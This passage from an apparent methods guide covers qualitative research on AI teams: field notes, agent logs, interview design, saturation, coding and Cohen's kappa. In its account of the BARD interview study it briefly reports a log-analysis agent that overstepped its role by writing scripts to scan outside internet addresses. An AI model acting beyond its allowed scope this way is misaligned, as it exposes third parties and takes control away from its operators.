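The developers learned that recording might change the conversations, put teachers off and damage the trust that consultations depend on. The project manager added that getting consent would mean extra work and that the centre saw no direct benefit, and said, "I wasn't going to push". So the team staged consultations instead. It could recruit only four participants, the transcripts were full of hesitations and filler that someone would have had to edit out, and people talk to a consultant differently from how they type to a chatbot.

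Next the developers reversed the roles and built a simulator that played a teacher with a problem, and experts typed advice to it. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour and working in their own time, produced over 130 dialogues. One said the problems soon became repetitive and they could manage at most two or three conversations at a time. This expert looked for the more interesting problems to stay engaged. If others did the same, the range of topics in the data partly reflects which problems the experts found interesting enough to answer.

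The team judged that 130 dialogues were enough for testing but too few and too similar for training, so it generated synthetic dialogues modelled on the experts' until it had 1,000. It had no time to evaluate these directly and assessed only what the chatbot produced after training on them.

Testing went through a similar series of substitutions. The developers drafted scoring criteria from online guides to good practice, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve them. A second language model, called an LLM-as-a-judge, would then apply the criteria. Some experts had trouble remembering that they were there to assess the criteria, not the chatbot. When the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, the task was so tedious that the developers took it over, reasoning that they now had a fair idea of how an expert would judge. They also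 adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones. The technical lead said its scores were still not always consistent.

The team could truthfully write in a final report that it had trained this chatbot on 1,000 dialogues modelled on expert advice and tested it against criteria developed with experts. A careful team would also mention the simulator and the number of experts, but probably not that nobody made the recordings, or why developers ended up giving the ratings. Each step was sensible given the time available, but each took the data or the test further from a real consultation. Someone who knew the whole sequence would want to check whether the problems teachers bring to the centre resemble those the simulator generated, but someone who had read only the report would have little reason to ask.

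The report would probably also omit the experts' misgivings. One told Szymanski that the simulator was getting "all my tips and tricks" while the project tried to take over the job. Others were comfortable contributing because colleagues at their own university ran the project. They would have been less comfortable helping a company, so a commercial team might not get the same cooperation.

The published paper quotes participants at length but includes no extracts from the field notes, so readers cannot tell which of these steps Szymanski watched and which the developers described to her afterwards. This matters for the first step, because the paper's summary attributes the end of the recording plan to privacy, while the project manager also mentions the workload and the centre's lack of interest. A note from that week might show which of these reasons people discussed at the time.

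### Work on screens, in chat and in code

Much of an AI team's visible work is typing, so an observer can sit beside a programmer or follow a shared screen, note which file or tool is open and when it changes, and save her questions for a pause. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers observed 13 experienced developers in single sessions between August and October 2025 as they carried out a realistic task with AI coding tools. A single session shows how someone handles a task they were willing to demonstrate, but only a longer stay is likely to include an afternoon spent on a broken installation.

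The observer saves chat messages with their dates and channels, and notes what was happening in the office at the time. She also has to learn the team's chat habits. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, interviewed 17 people at a large technology company, one of whom explained that colleagues use emoji reactions to show that they have seen something or that someone has dealt with it. A fieldworker who copies a thread's text but leaves out the thumbs-up may record an accepted request as an ignored one.

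Code repositories keep a history of commits, which are saved changes with an author and a time. This is the best source for the order of events, but totals can be misleading. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied six weeks of AI agents editing his own repository of personal documents. Of the 929 commits since he created it, 336 came from automatic synchronisation and represent no work by anyone. He also compiled a list of 118 failures by the agents, 48 of which were cases of out-of-date documentation. He found 35 of those 48 on a single day, when he ran an audit. A graph of the failures by date therefore has a spike on the day of the audit, which gives little indication of when the documents went out of date.

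When a team works in several places, following one decision usually makes more sense than following one office. At the start-up, the observer could trace the 40 essays from the contractor who supplied them through a spreadsheet, a video call and a commit, and record each step on one timeline in a single time zone. It also helps to sit in on some calls from the contractor's end, because people there may have plenty to say once the call is over.

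Workers hide some of what they do on screen. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, point out that many use language models without their managers' approval and conceal or play down this use when asked. They invited people to regular meetings away from the workplace, where participants shared their conversations with the models and explained what they had been trying to do. The first group, eight master's students on placements in fields such as law and public policy, met over seven months and donated more than 600 conversations. At an AI company, where using the tools may be expected, people might be more tempted to exaggerate their use.

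Researchers need separate consent to collect records such as prompt histories. Someone who agrees to an observer in a meeting has not agreed to hand over a year of prompts, which may contain customers' details or complaints about a colleague. The participants in *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of software engineers, consented specifically to the researchers keeping their prompt histories and code. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi extracted only counts from 74 transcripts of his own sessions with a coding agent because the transcripts contained personal data.

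### When AI agents write the code or run the experiments

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as editing files, running programs and reading the results. Studies from 2026 describe agents doing a good part of a team's work. For a fieldworker, they are unusual team members because software can record nearly everything they do. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that every prompt, handoff and use of a tool can be logged, but it also says that its own analysis of such records is no substitute for field studies.

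In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied three sessions, totalling more than 50 hours, in which one scientist directed a group of agents at an X-ray facility. The researchers kept every message and used language models to trace who had proposed, decided and corrected what across hundreds of exchanges, which an observer with a notebook could not have reconstructed. In each session, most corrections involved at least two participants. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps of 0.01 mm, but the scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found the fault in the code.

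But even a complete log has to be interpreted, as field notes do. In this record, the scientist's share of the ideas depended on how they were counted. The scientist wrote 58 to 72 per cent of the messages whose main purpose was to put forward an idea. However, the agents' messages were long and often contained several ideas, and when each idea was counted separately, the lead agent proposed about half and the scientist about a fifth. Judgement was also hard to identify. In a sample of messages containing ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, the automated analysis found interpretation or judgement in 90 per cent, while two human readers with the same instructions found it in 65 and 49 per cent.

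Reasons are harder to find in logs than actions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that logs usually preserve inputs, outputs and timing well. Fewer include the agent's reasoning, its permissions at the time, or the links between what one agent did and what another did next. When the reasoning is missing, some tools infer a plausible version from the agent's inputs and outputs. A fieldworker who copies that version into her notes should record it under interpretation.

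Researchers can have an agent write down its reasons as it works. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about a hundred machine-learning experiments over ten weeks. The agent had to enter its motivation in a research log before each experiment and the result afterwards. As with same-day notes, this order is valuable because nobody can adjust the motivation to fit the outcome. The researchers also listed every human intervention. At one point they gave the agent a menu of five example directions, and its later experiments included versions of all five. Without the list of interventions, a reader of the log could have credited the agent with choosing those directions.

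The length of these records is another difficulty. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (2026) reports that one session with a coding agent can produce a log of over ten thousand lines. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), seven people outside the core team helped to analyse the logs, and the project also used AI to analyse them.

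Researchers can use field notes to decide where to look in such a record. Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, studied twelve weeks in which one of them, a software engineering professor, built a system with coding agents and read almost none of the code they wrote. The repository has 18,662 commits from the project, over 200 a day. The professor wrote 88 field notes about episodes he thought important, and the researchers traced the themes in them back to the commits. The notes add something the commits lack, a record of which failures he took to be symptoms of a larger problem. Their obvious weakness is that he was observing himself. In one he writes that an idea "saved about a day of Sonnet agents working steadily", which mixes an event, an estimate and a favourable verdict on his own idea. The notes also omit anything he failed to notice, which could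 be a lot because he read so little of the code.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for having a person present. Two doctoral students worked shifts for fourteen months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts check alerts for signs of a break-in, and built an AI assistant for the job. In the first four weeks after they offered it to colleagues, the logs show only three tickets handled with it. After they made it attach screenshots of its sources, analysts used it on 105 tickets over the next two months. The logs don't show why use rose, but the students knew the likely reason because analysts had told them that they always put screenshots in their own reports, and one had insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. With so few tickets beforehand, the numbers alone would be weak evidence that the screenshots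 made the difference. The students also had an interest in their own tool doing well.

Their comparison of the assistant's drafts with the reports analysts filed also showed that the analysts had relevant knowledge that was not in the logs. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert, set off by a kind of network tunnel that would look suspicious in many places but, as the analysts knew without looking it up, is ordinary on a campus where students run their own machines.

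Agents can also change what people are willing to put in writing. At the company that Qadri and colleagues studied, more than 20 teams had an agent in their group chats, and people and agents exchanged more than 41,000 messages over five months. The agent turned informal brainstorming into documents that would look like completed work in a log, but one participant said nobody had ever opened them. Other participants did not trust the agent to be discreet and moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels it could not read. A researcher who relied on the agent's records would not know those conversations had happened, while one who had spent months with the teams might hear about them or be invited in. She would then have to ask again what she may write down.

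## How is an interview study of AI developers designed?

The interviewer who visits the essay-marking start-up and fifteen other companies has about an hour with each person. An observer who misses a question on Monday can still ask it on Friday, but an interviewer often gets only one appointment, so she has to make most of her decisions before it starts.

### From a research question to an interview guide

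A researcher may want to know how AI teams come to stop reporting a metric. She should not ask an engineer this directly, because he would have to generalise on the spot and might well describe how teams ought to decide. But he can remember the last metric his team stopped using, who used to look at it, and what else the team had to finish that week. If she collects such memories from thirty people, she can generalise from them herself.

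An interview guide usually asks about events before opinions. Developers who first say that their team always reports its weak results may feel bound to tell stories that fit. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) asked university students about getting help with their studies, moving from concrete experiences to feelings and then to general reflections.

Their guide had two main parts, one about a time when the student needed help and got it, and one about a time when the student needed it but did not ask. Each part had a yes-or-no question to check that the student had had such an experience, then six open questions with suggested probes (follow-up prompts that draw out detail). The same pairing would suit a study of metrics, with questions about both metrics that teams kept and metrics they dropped. If the interviewer asks only about dropped metrics, she will hear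 about deadlines and small samples, but she won't know whether teams that kept their metrics faced the same problems.

The researchers cut a third part of the interview guide after three days because the human interviewers rarely reached it in their half-hour slots. Guides tend to be too long, and a couple of pilot interviews will show which questions to cut. The interviewers also had general rules, such as avoiding leading questions and asking one question at a time. The second rule is easy to break. If an interviewer asks "who decided, and were you happy with it?", the engineer can answer only the second half.

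### Asking about the last model the team held back

"Do you care about fairness?" is a weak interview question. Nearly everyone will say yes, and a yes commits them to nothing. A lawyer and an engineer may also mean different things by "fairness", and the answer contains no event that the interviewer could ask anyone else about. A better version asks for a story:

> Could you tell me about the last model your team held back when it could have released it, starting from when somebody first had doubts?

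Three probes go with it:

- What did that person have in front of them at the time?
- Who wanted to release it anyway, and what was their argument?
- What had changed by the time you released it, if you did?

The first probe separates a test result from a complaint or a hunch. The second brings out the disagreement, which people tend not to mention once a team has settled it. The third shows what the team did about the problem, which is sometimes only to change the deadline.

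None of this mentions fairness. If the engineer brings it up himself, the interviewer has the kind of volunteered remark that Becker valued. If he doesn't, she can ask near the end whether anyone looked at the results for different groups of pupils, and record that she raised the subject.

If a team has never held back a model, the interviewer can ask about the release its members argued over most. Asking about held-back models favours dramatic cases, because a team that catches its problems early may have no such story to tell, which does not mean the team was careless.

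### Putting a report on the table

People remember more and speak more precisely when they can see what they are discussing. The interviewer could bring the start-up's two public reports, the earlier one with three metrics and the later one with two, and ask the engineer to explain the tables as he would to a new colleague. He will probably notice the missing metric himself. If he doesn't, she can raise it without accusing anyone by pointing out that one table has three rows and the other has two.

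A live dashboard is better still, if he can share it. He may click on a filter she would not have known to ask about, or point to a figure and mention that it comes from 40 essays. But the dashboard keeps the conversation on what it displays. This suits the engineer better than the former teacher, whose objection was about something the numbers measured badly. The company may also have to approve sharing it.

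Reading public documents before an interview leaves more of the interview for things that nobody has written down. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight projects in farming, health, education and law. Before interviewing 10 developers and 7 domain experts, they read research papers, web articles and model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and where it fails. They used these to prepare their questions and checked the details with the people they interviewed.

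### What an expert can tell, and how to check it

Most interviews with AI developers are expert interviews, in which the researcher wants to learn what someone knows because of their position. The sociologists Alexander Bogner, Beate Littig and Wolfgang Menz edited a standard collection on the method, *Interviewing Experts* (2009). Researchers in this tradition distinguish between the facts an expert supplies, inside knowledge of how things get done, and the expert's own interpretations, each of which needs different checks.

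| What the expert supplies | Example from the start-up | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "The test set has 40 second-language essays" | Open the file and count |
| Inside knowledge of a process | "The product manager sees the table before the founder does" | Ask others who took part, and compare messages and the history of changes to the code |
| Interpretation | "That number was mostly noise" | Ask people in other positions how they see it, and ask him what would change his mind |

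One sentence can need more than one check. Anyone can test the engineer's claim about noise. Agreement fell from 32 of 40 essays to 28, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, so he was right that the number was unreliable. The calculation does not show whether he deleted the column for that reason, and his word is evidence of it but not proof.

Dennison and colleagues followed up by sending participants a seven-to-nine-page summary of each project and asking for corrections. They made every factual correction, but where participants disagreed with an interpretation, they recorded the disagreement and considered it when revising their analysis. This seems right, because the developer knows better than the researcher which languages the system supports, but not necessarily why the project succeeded.

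Who counts as an expert depends on the question. The head of research may know why the company bought labels from a contractor, but an annotator knows best how annotators handle an essay that fits none of the grades.

### How much the interviewer needs to know about AI

An interviewer probably knows enough about the technology if she can explain the team's main metric in her own words and name one way it could be misleading. She doesn't need to be able to train the model. But if she doesn't know what a test set is, she will spend much of the hour learning things she could have read in a textbook, and she won't think to ask how many essays a noisy number was based on.

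An interviewer who knows too much about the work may fail to ask for explanations. If an engineer mentions "the usual trouble with the labels" and she has trained models herself, she may nod and move on, leaving the trouble unexplained in the transcript. She should ask him to spell it out, even at the risk of sounding slow.

Two of the four researchers in Dennison and colleagues' study had helped build three of the eight systems. Their experience informed the questions, but neither took part in the interviews. A colleague with few previous ties to the participants conducted them all. Insiders tend to know what to ask, but a developer may be reluctant to criticise a system in front of someone who built it.

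### The BARD study: 36 interviews about AI agents

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) describes its study design in unusual detail. The researchers wanted to know how teams work out what an AI agent must do, which software engineers call requirements engineering. This is difficult because an agent can respond differently to the same input on different days, so a team often cannot specify an exact output.

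The researchers interviewed 36 practitioners for 60 to 90 minutes each, with two or three interviewers in every session so that the questioning never depended on one person. Each session began with an introduction and notices about personal data and research ethics. The interviewers then went through the stages of traditional requirements work (scoping, analysis and validation) with the participant, whom they encouraged to use their own vocabulary. The team included specialists in qualitative methods and in generative AI, so participants also spoke to people with different backgrounds. However, the conversations alone took between 72 and 162 hours of researchers' time, and some participants may have found three interviewers intimidating.

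The researchers found participants through their professional contacts, referrals from early participants and a public LinkedIn post. They worked in three rounds, analysing interviews as they went and then looking for people who could fill the gaps, a procedure called theoretical sampling. Of the 36 participants, 26 were software developers or engineers and 29 were men. Twenty-two worked in Europe, eight in Canada and six in the United States. Just over half built systems for outside clients, and none worked in a team of more than 30 people. The study therefore provides little evidence about frontier companies. It also excluded people who had no part in working out requirements, so it may have missed teams in which nobody did this work.

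Its main result is a theory called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD), in which teams discover requirements through a repeating loop. They scope a need, build the agent, evaluate its behaviour, and use its failures to identify unwritten requirements for the next round. One participant described a log-analysis agent that took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses. He proposed thoroughly rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Over successive rounds, the requirements change from a specification into a set of tests for behaviour that the client will accept.

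The researchers also report exceptions. One participant's team wrote a simple specification at the start of a small project, and it held up well. Another participant described the work as a series of prototypes instead of a loop.

The evidence seems stronger for the finding that developers discover requirements through failure than for the division into phases. The interview guide included questions about scoping and validation, so it is not surprising that scoping and evaluation appear in the theory. The researchers note that they relied on what participants told them and did not examine prompts or test suites. If participants had brought the first and latest versions of a system prompt, the interviewers could have asked what caused each change.

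Cannavale and colleagues followed up by taking the finished theory back to six participants, who found it clear and confirmed it. This is mild support, because a general loop is easy to recognise and people may be polite about it. The participants' new details are more useful. They said that the system prompt often replaces a separate specification, and that legal compliance can block a requirement before anyone tests it.

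### How many interviews are enough?

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new codes (labels that analysts attach to transcript passages) or no new understanding, depending on the definition. In the BARD study, saturation meant that the last 11 interviews had added no new properties or relationships to the theory.

Much of the advice about how many interviews to conduct goes back to *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* by Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006). They analysed 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about how honestly people report their sexual behaviour to researchers, counting the codes after every six interviews. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 had appeared after six interviews and 100 after twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more. They concluded that twelve interviews should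 be enough to understand common perceptions in a fairly similar group of people.

These percentages are shares of the codes that the researchers found, and nobody knows how many more they would have found in another sixty interviews. Guest and colleagues also set conditions that later users of the number often forget. Their participants were alike in relevant ways, the topic was narrow, and everyone answered the same questions in the same order. AI developers are a much more varied group. For comparisons between groups, Guest and colleagues suggest interviewing twelve people in each, so a study comparing engineers with annotators would need at least 24.

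Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed later tests of the same kind. Excluding a few outliers, studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, averaging 12 or 13. The results agree closely, but most of the studies concerned health and fairly similar participants, and most measured saturation by counting codes. Understanding what a code means takes more interviews. In one study of HIV patients, nine interviews produced 91 per cent of the codes, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to feel they fully understood the issues. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, give similar guidelines of 9 interviews for themes and 24 for meaning.

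For the start-up, nine interviews might be enough to produce the code "small sample" for teams saying they drop metrics because of small samples. Researchers would need many more interviews to understand when a small sample is the reason and when it is an excuse.

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to using saturation in the kind of analysis they practise. They argue that analysts create themes by interpreting what people said, whereas counting new codes assumes that the meanings are already in the transcripts. In their view, a later reading can always produce something new, so deciding when to stop is a judgement that nobody can fully make in advance. They also show that researchers have cited the number twelve without its original conditions. In one case, researchers analysing videos cited Guest and colleagues for twelve as the minimum sample. Another paper cited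 Braun and Clarke themselves as recommending at least twelve interviews to reach saturation, which they say they never did.

The objection is strong when a study aims to interpret something, such as what "responsibility" means to engineers who release models. It is weaker when the study aims to compile a list. If a company wants to know the common reasons why teams drop metrics, and the last ten interviews have added no new reason, it has some grounds to stop interviewing, though it would still have to say what counted as a new reason.

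### The chance of hearing a view at least once

A short calculation shows what a small sample can miss. Suppose that a share p of all developers holds some view, and that the researcher picks interviewees at random. The chance that one interviewee does not hold the view is 1 − p. If the picks are independent, the chance that none of n interviewees holds it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them holds it is therefore

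1 − (1 − p)^n

If one developer in ten holds a view, the chance of interviewing at least one person who holds it is 72 per cent with 12 interviews and 90 per cent with 22. But some people who hold a view will keep it to themselves, especially if it concerns their employer. If only half would voice it, the researcher has to use 0.05 instead of 0.1 in the calculation.

| A view held by 10% of developers | 12 interviews | 22 interviews |
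|---|---|---|
| All who hold it voice it | 72% | 90% |
| Half of those who hold it voice it | 46% | 68% |

In the second case, getting back to 90 per cent would take 45 interviews. Guest and colleagues note in a footnote that someone who doesn't mention a thing may still consider it important.

The formula suggests that BARD's total sample size is more reassuring than the run of interviews at the end that produced nothing new. There is a 31 per cent chance that 11 interviews in a row would miss a view held by one developer in ten. The chance that all 36 would miss it is only about 2 per cent, or 16 per cent if half the developers who held it did not mention it.

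All these figures assume that participants are picked randomly and independently, which is true of hardly any interview study of developers. Early participants refer their colleagues, who may share their opinions. If twelve interviewees come from four companies, and everyone in a company thinks alike, they count as only four independent picks, and the chance of hearing the view falls from 72 to 34 per cent. Volunteers also differ from people who don't take part. If everyone who holds a view has signed an agreement not to discuss it, no number of interviews will reveal it. A view can also be overrepresented, because people with a grievance may be keen to talk, and a researcher who deliberately seeks out opponents of a release will hear opposition sooner than the formula predicts.

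Hennink and Kaiser reject such formulas for this reason, and also because researchers rarely know beforehand how common a view is. They warn of "a misleading veil of scientific authenticity". This criticism is fair when the formula is used to choose a sample size, but it is still useful as a warning that, even under ideal conditions, twelve interviews will quite often miss what a minority thinks.

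### Letting an AI system ask the questions

Samples stay small mainly because interviewers have limited time, and AI-led interviewing largely removes that limit. Anthropic (2025) tested Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that runs on its model Claude, on 1,250 professionals. Claude drafted a plan from the research goals, and staff edited it. Claude then held written conversations of 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers, and a researcher worked with it on the analysis. The conversations totaled more than 200 hours, compared with 36 to 54 for BARD, although each BARD participant had at least four times as long to explain.

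Most of these participants were not developers. They came from crowdworking platforms and talked about how they use AI at work. Almost 98 per cent rated their satisfaction at five or more out of seven, which suggests that people don't mind such interviews but doesn't show what a human interviewer would have learned from them. Anthropic notes that a text-only interviewer cannot hear tone of voice or see facial expressions. It would have missed the former teacher's hesitation at the start-up before she said she had thought the removal was temporary.

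The experiment by Guven and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. They randomly assigned 41 students to a chat interview with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert person, both using the same guide. The AI system asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers asked 14, mainly because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question and they took 39. The AI system also collected 65 per cent more text per interview. Students' answers to the AI system were shorter, at 112 characters against 150, but with so few participants this difference could be chance. Coders rated the two sets of answers about equally specific, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

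Students skipped 22 questions, all of them in AI-led interviews. The researchers can't say why, but the system may have become repetitive by probing up to its limit. In 7 of the 20 AI-led interviews, it used every question the guide allowed. The chat format probably also held back the human interviewers, who are likely to do better face to face. But the AI system ran on a small model, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result doesn't show what those could do.

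*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also reports mixed results. AI-led interviews covered more themes than human-led ones in three of four topic areas, including 3.32 themes against 1.79 on which brands people knew. Human interviewers got deeper answers about how people used the products and felt about them. AI interviewers may be thorough at collecting items for a list but less good at following up on feelings, though one study of consumers is weak evidence for that.

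In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) used a customised version of ChatGPT to interview 66 software professionals and students in Brazil for 10 to 15 minutes each, and collected all the interviews within three days. About nine in ten participants felt comfortable, but 19 found the questions generic, 19 thought the system was not sensitive enough to their answers, and 18 wanted more depth. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, and participants might have had the same complaints about a hurried research assistant. A more serious weakness is that the researchers received only summaries written by the AI system, so they could not check what participants had said.

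None of these studies compares an AI system with an expert interviewer questioning a developer about a particular decision, where probing matters most. For now, AI-led interviews look most useful as a first pass. A researcher could use them to ask 300 developers whether their team had dropped a metric in the past year, then interview a dozen of those developers herself with the reports in front of them.

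She would also have to consider where the answers go. Gheyi and colleagues' participants used their own ChatGPT accounts, so OpenAI may have kept their answers, and 15 of the 66 had concerns about privacy. An engineer at a rival company might say nothing about an unreleased model. Guven and colleagues avoided this problem by running their model on a machine they controlled, but that model was a weaker interviewer.

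## How do field notes and transcripts become findings?

By the end of her stay at the essay-marking start-up, the observer has several hundred pages of notes, and the interviewer has transcripts from sixteen companies. Both begin with qualitative coding, which means labelling passages by what they show. They then compare passages that share a label, or code, and work out what they can claim.

### One passage, from the notes to a claim

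On the day after the column disappeared, in this invented example, the engineer brings it up while the observer is making tea:

> "It's forty essays, it jumps about every week. If the customer sees seventy they'll ask why, and I've got nothing to tell them."

She labels the first sentence "small sample" and the second "no answer for the customer". Both codes stay close to what he said. A code like "hiding bad results" would have been a conclusion, and it was too early in the analysis to draw one.

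Over the next few weeks she labels other passages similarly. In one, the product manager takes a chart out of a presentation because the one colleague who understands it will be on holiday. In another, an engineer who wants to add a new error rate must first say who will answer questions about it. She groups these codes under "having to answer for a number". After rereading them, she drafts the theme that people here treat showing a number as a promise to explain it. From this she makes a claim that could turn out to be false: before a customer demonstration, the team removes any number it cannot explain.

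Then she finds a counterexample. In the week before the next demonstration, agreement on handwritten essays falls from 84 to 72 per cent. The figure comes from only 25 essays and nobody can explain the fall, but the team keeps it in the table. Her notes from a fortnight earlier mention an e-mail in which the customer asked for that figure, and leaving it out would have led to an awkward question. So she changes her claim to say that when a demonstration is close and the team cannot explain a number, it drops the number unless the customer is expecting it.

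The new claim fits both episodes only because she wrote it to. The episodes also differ in other ways, since the product manager was editing the table in the second one. She needs a third episode to test the claim.

She could easily have missed the counterexample. People talked about the removed column, but nobody mentioned the figure that stayed, so she had no passage to label. She found the counterexample in her dated copies of the table.

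### What three procedures produce

Analysts can take the same notes in different directions, depending on the procedure they follow.

| Procedure | What the analyst does | Result | At the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic analysis | Labels passages and looks for a meaning they share | Themes | "Showing a number is a promise to explain it" |
| Grounded theory | Alternates between collecting and analysing data, choosing new cases to develop the theory | A theory that relates concepts to each other | "Whether an unexplained number goes depends on whether the customer expects it" |
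| Process analysis | Puts events in order and asks how each led to the next | An explanation of how something changed | "The deletion lasted because each Monday's table began as a copy of the last one" |

In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke divide thematic analysis into six phases. The analyst reads the data closely and makes notes, labels the data, generates initial themes, reviews them, defines and names them, and writes the report. Experienced analysts move back and forth between the phases. In *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, they distinguish themes from topic summaries. "Reasons for dropping a metric" is a topic summary, because the answers under it may have nothing in common except the question. A theme has a central idea that unites the passages. Many interview studies report topic summaries and call them themes. Topic summaries require much less interpretation,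 but they may be enough for a company that wants a list of reasons.

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). The analyst codes the data without a preset list of codes, looks for relationships among the codes, and then concentrates on the few most important to the emerging theory. She collects more data whenever the theory has a gap, as the BARD researchers did. Glaser and Strauss wrote of discovering theory in data, but Kathy Charmaz later argued that researchers construct it together with the people they study. Authors often use the name loosely. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) reviewed papers from two leading conferences on how people use computers. Of the 249 papers that named a method, 44 invoked grounded theory, but most of those described a variation,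 such as "a grounded approach".

Both procedures can lose the order of events, because gathering all the passages with one code takes them out of sequence. Process analysis keeps the sequence. *Strategies for theorizing from process data* (Langley, 1999) compares several ways of doing this, including writing a narrative of the case, drawing a chart of events and dividing the history into periods. Unlike the themes, the sequence at the start-up explains how the column could have stayed out of later tables. The former teacher thought its removal was temporary, and on the Thursday it may have been. But the next table began as a copy of the one without the column, so somebody would have had to decide to put it back.

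Langley recommends combining strategies, and warns that none produces theory without an "uncodifiable creative leap". The observer made such a leap when she connected the customer's e-mail with the figure that stayed. Another analyst might not have connected them, so many readers want to know whether two people would find the same things in the same notes.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

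Suppose the observer and a colleague each read the same 100 passages and decide whether the code "no answer for the customer" applies. They work separately because an agreement score is meaningless if the coders have already discussed the passages, as Virginia Tech's *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* explains.

| | Colleague applies the code | Colleague does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer applies the code** | 20 | 10 |
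| **Observer does not** | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 85 passages, so observed agreement is 0.85. But some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random. The observer applies the code to 30 per cent of the passages and her colleague to 25 per cent. At those rates, chance alone would lead both to apply it to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the passages, and neither to apply it to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

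kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.625 just counts as "substantial" on the scale that most researchers cite, which comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. McDonald and colleagues point out that Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar coefficient called alpha, would not accept a value below 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Alpha for these 100 passages is 0.63, which is below his minimum even though the kappa for the same labels counts as substantial.

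Kappa is most useful when a code is rare. If two coders both apply "interrupted objection" to one passage, each applies it alone to three others, and neither applies it to the remaining 93, they agree on 94 per cent of the passages. But chance alone would produce about 92 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.22. The low score is informative because the coders agreed on only one of the seven passages where either saw an interrupted objection.

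### Should interpretation get a score?

McDonald and colleagues recommend such scores when several people divide the material between them, when they apply codes fixed in advance, or when a finding depends on counts. Their own study met these conditions. Two of them sorted 70 papers separately, reached a kappa of 0.85, and then split the rest. They also suggest using a score early to find codes that people understand differently. The observer, who helped label the essays and suspects she cares too much about them, might benefit from a colleague who never met the team.

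But McDonald and colleagues also give reasons not to calculate an agreement score. In grounded theory, the analyst keeps revising the codes, so a score would measure agreement on codes she is about to discard. Field notes may make full sense only to the person who was there. A colleague who reads "the teacher stops when the product manager asks about the server bill" cannot tell how he asked. Of the 251 papers that described their analysis, 32 used an agreement score, and none of the 13 that called their method ethnographic did.

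Braun and Clarke have a more fundamental objection to agreement scores. They accept that the scores suit some kinds of thematic analysis, in which researchers fix a codebook (a list of codes with definitions) and try to keep their own perspective out of the analysis. In their own version, reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's perspective is a resource and there is no fixed codebook. Demonstrating that coders agree is then "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless", because there is no single correct reading for them to agree on. A score could also do harm by encouraging coders to choose codes that are easy to agree on, such as "mentions sample size" rather than "treats a number as a promise".

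They are right about themes. Two engineers might agree perfectly that the column's removal was a "technical decision" and both miss what the former teacher saw. But counts still need to be reliable. If the interviewer reports that eleven of sixteen companies dropped a metric before a deadline, readers need to know whether someone else would also have counted eleven. She can calculate kappa for that code without calculating it for the themes.

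Researchers who reject intercoder agreement scores still have to show their reasoning, and a statement about who they are is not enough. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which examines 919 publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, warns that such statements are becoming a formality. Readers learn more when researchers show their original claim, the counterexample they found and how they revised the claim in response.

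### Language models as qualitative coders

If a language model could do the labelling, one researcher could analyse hundreds of transcripts. Researchers usually test whether a model can do it by comparing its labels with those of human experts.

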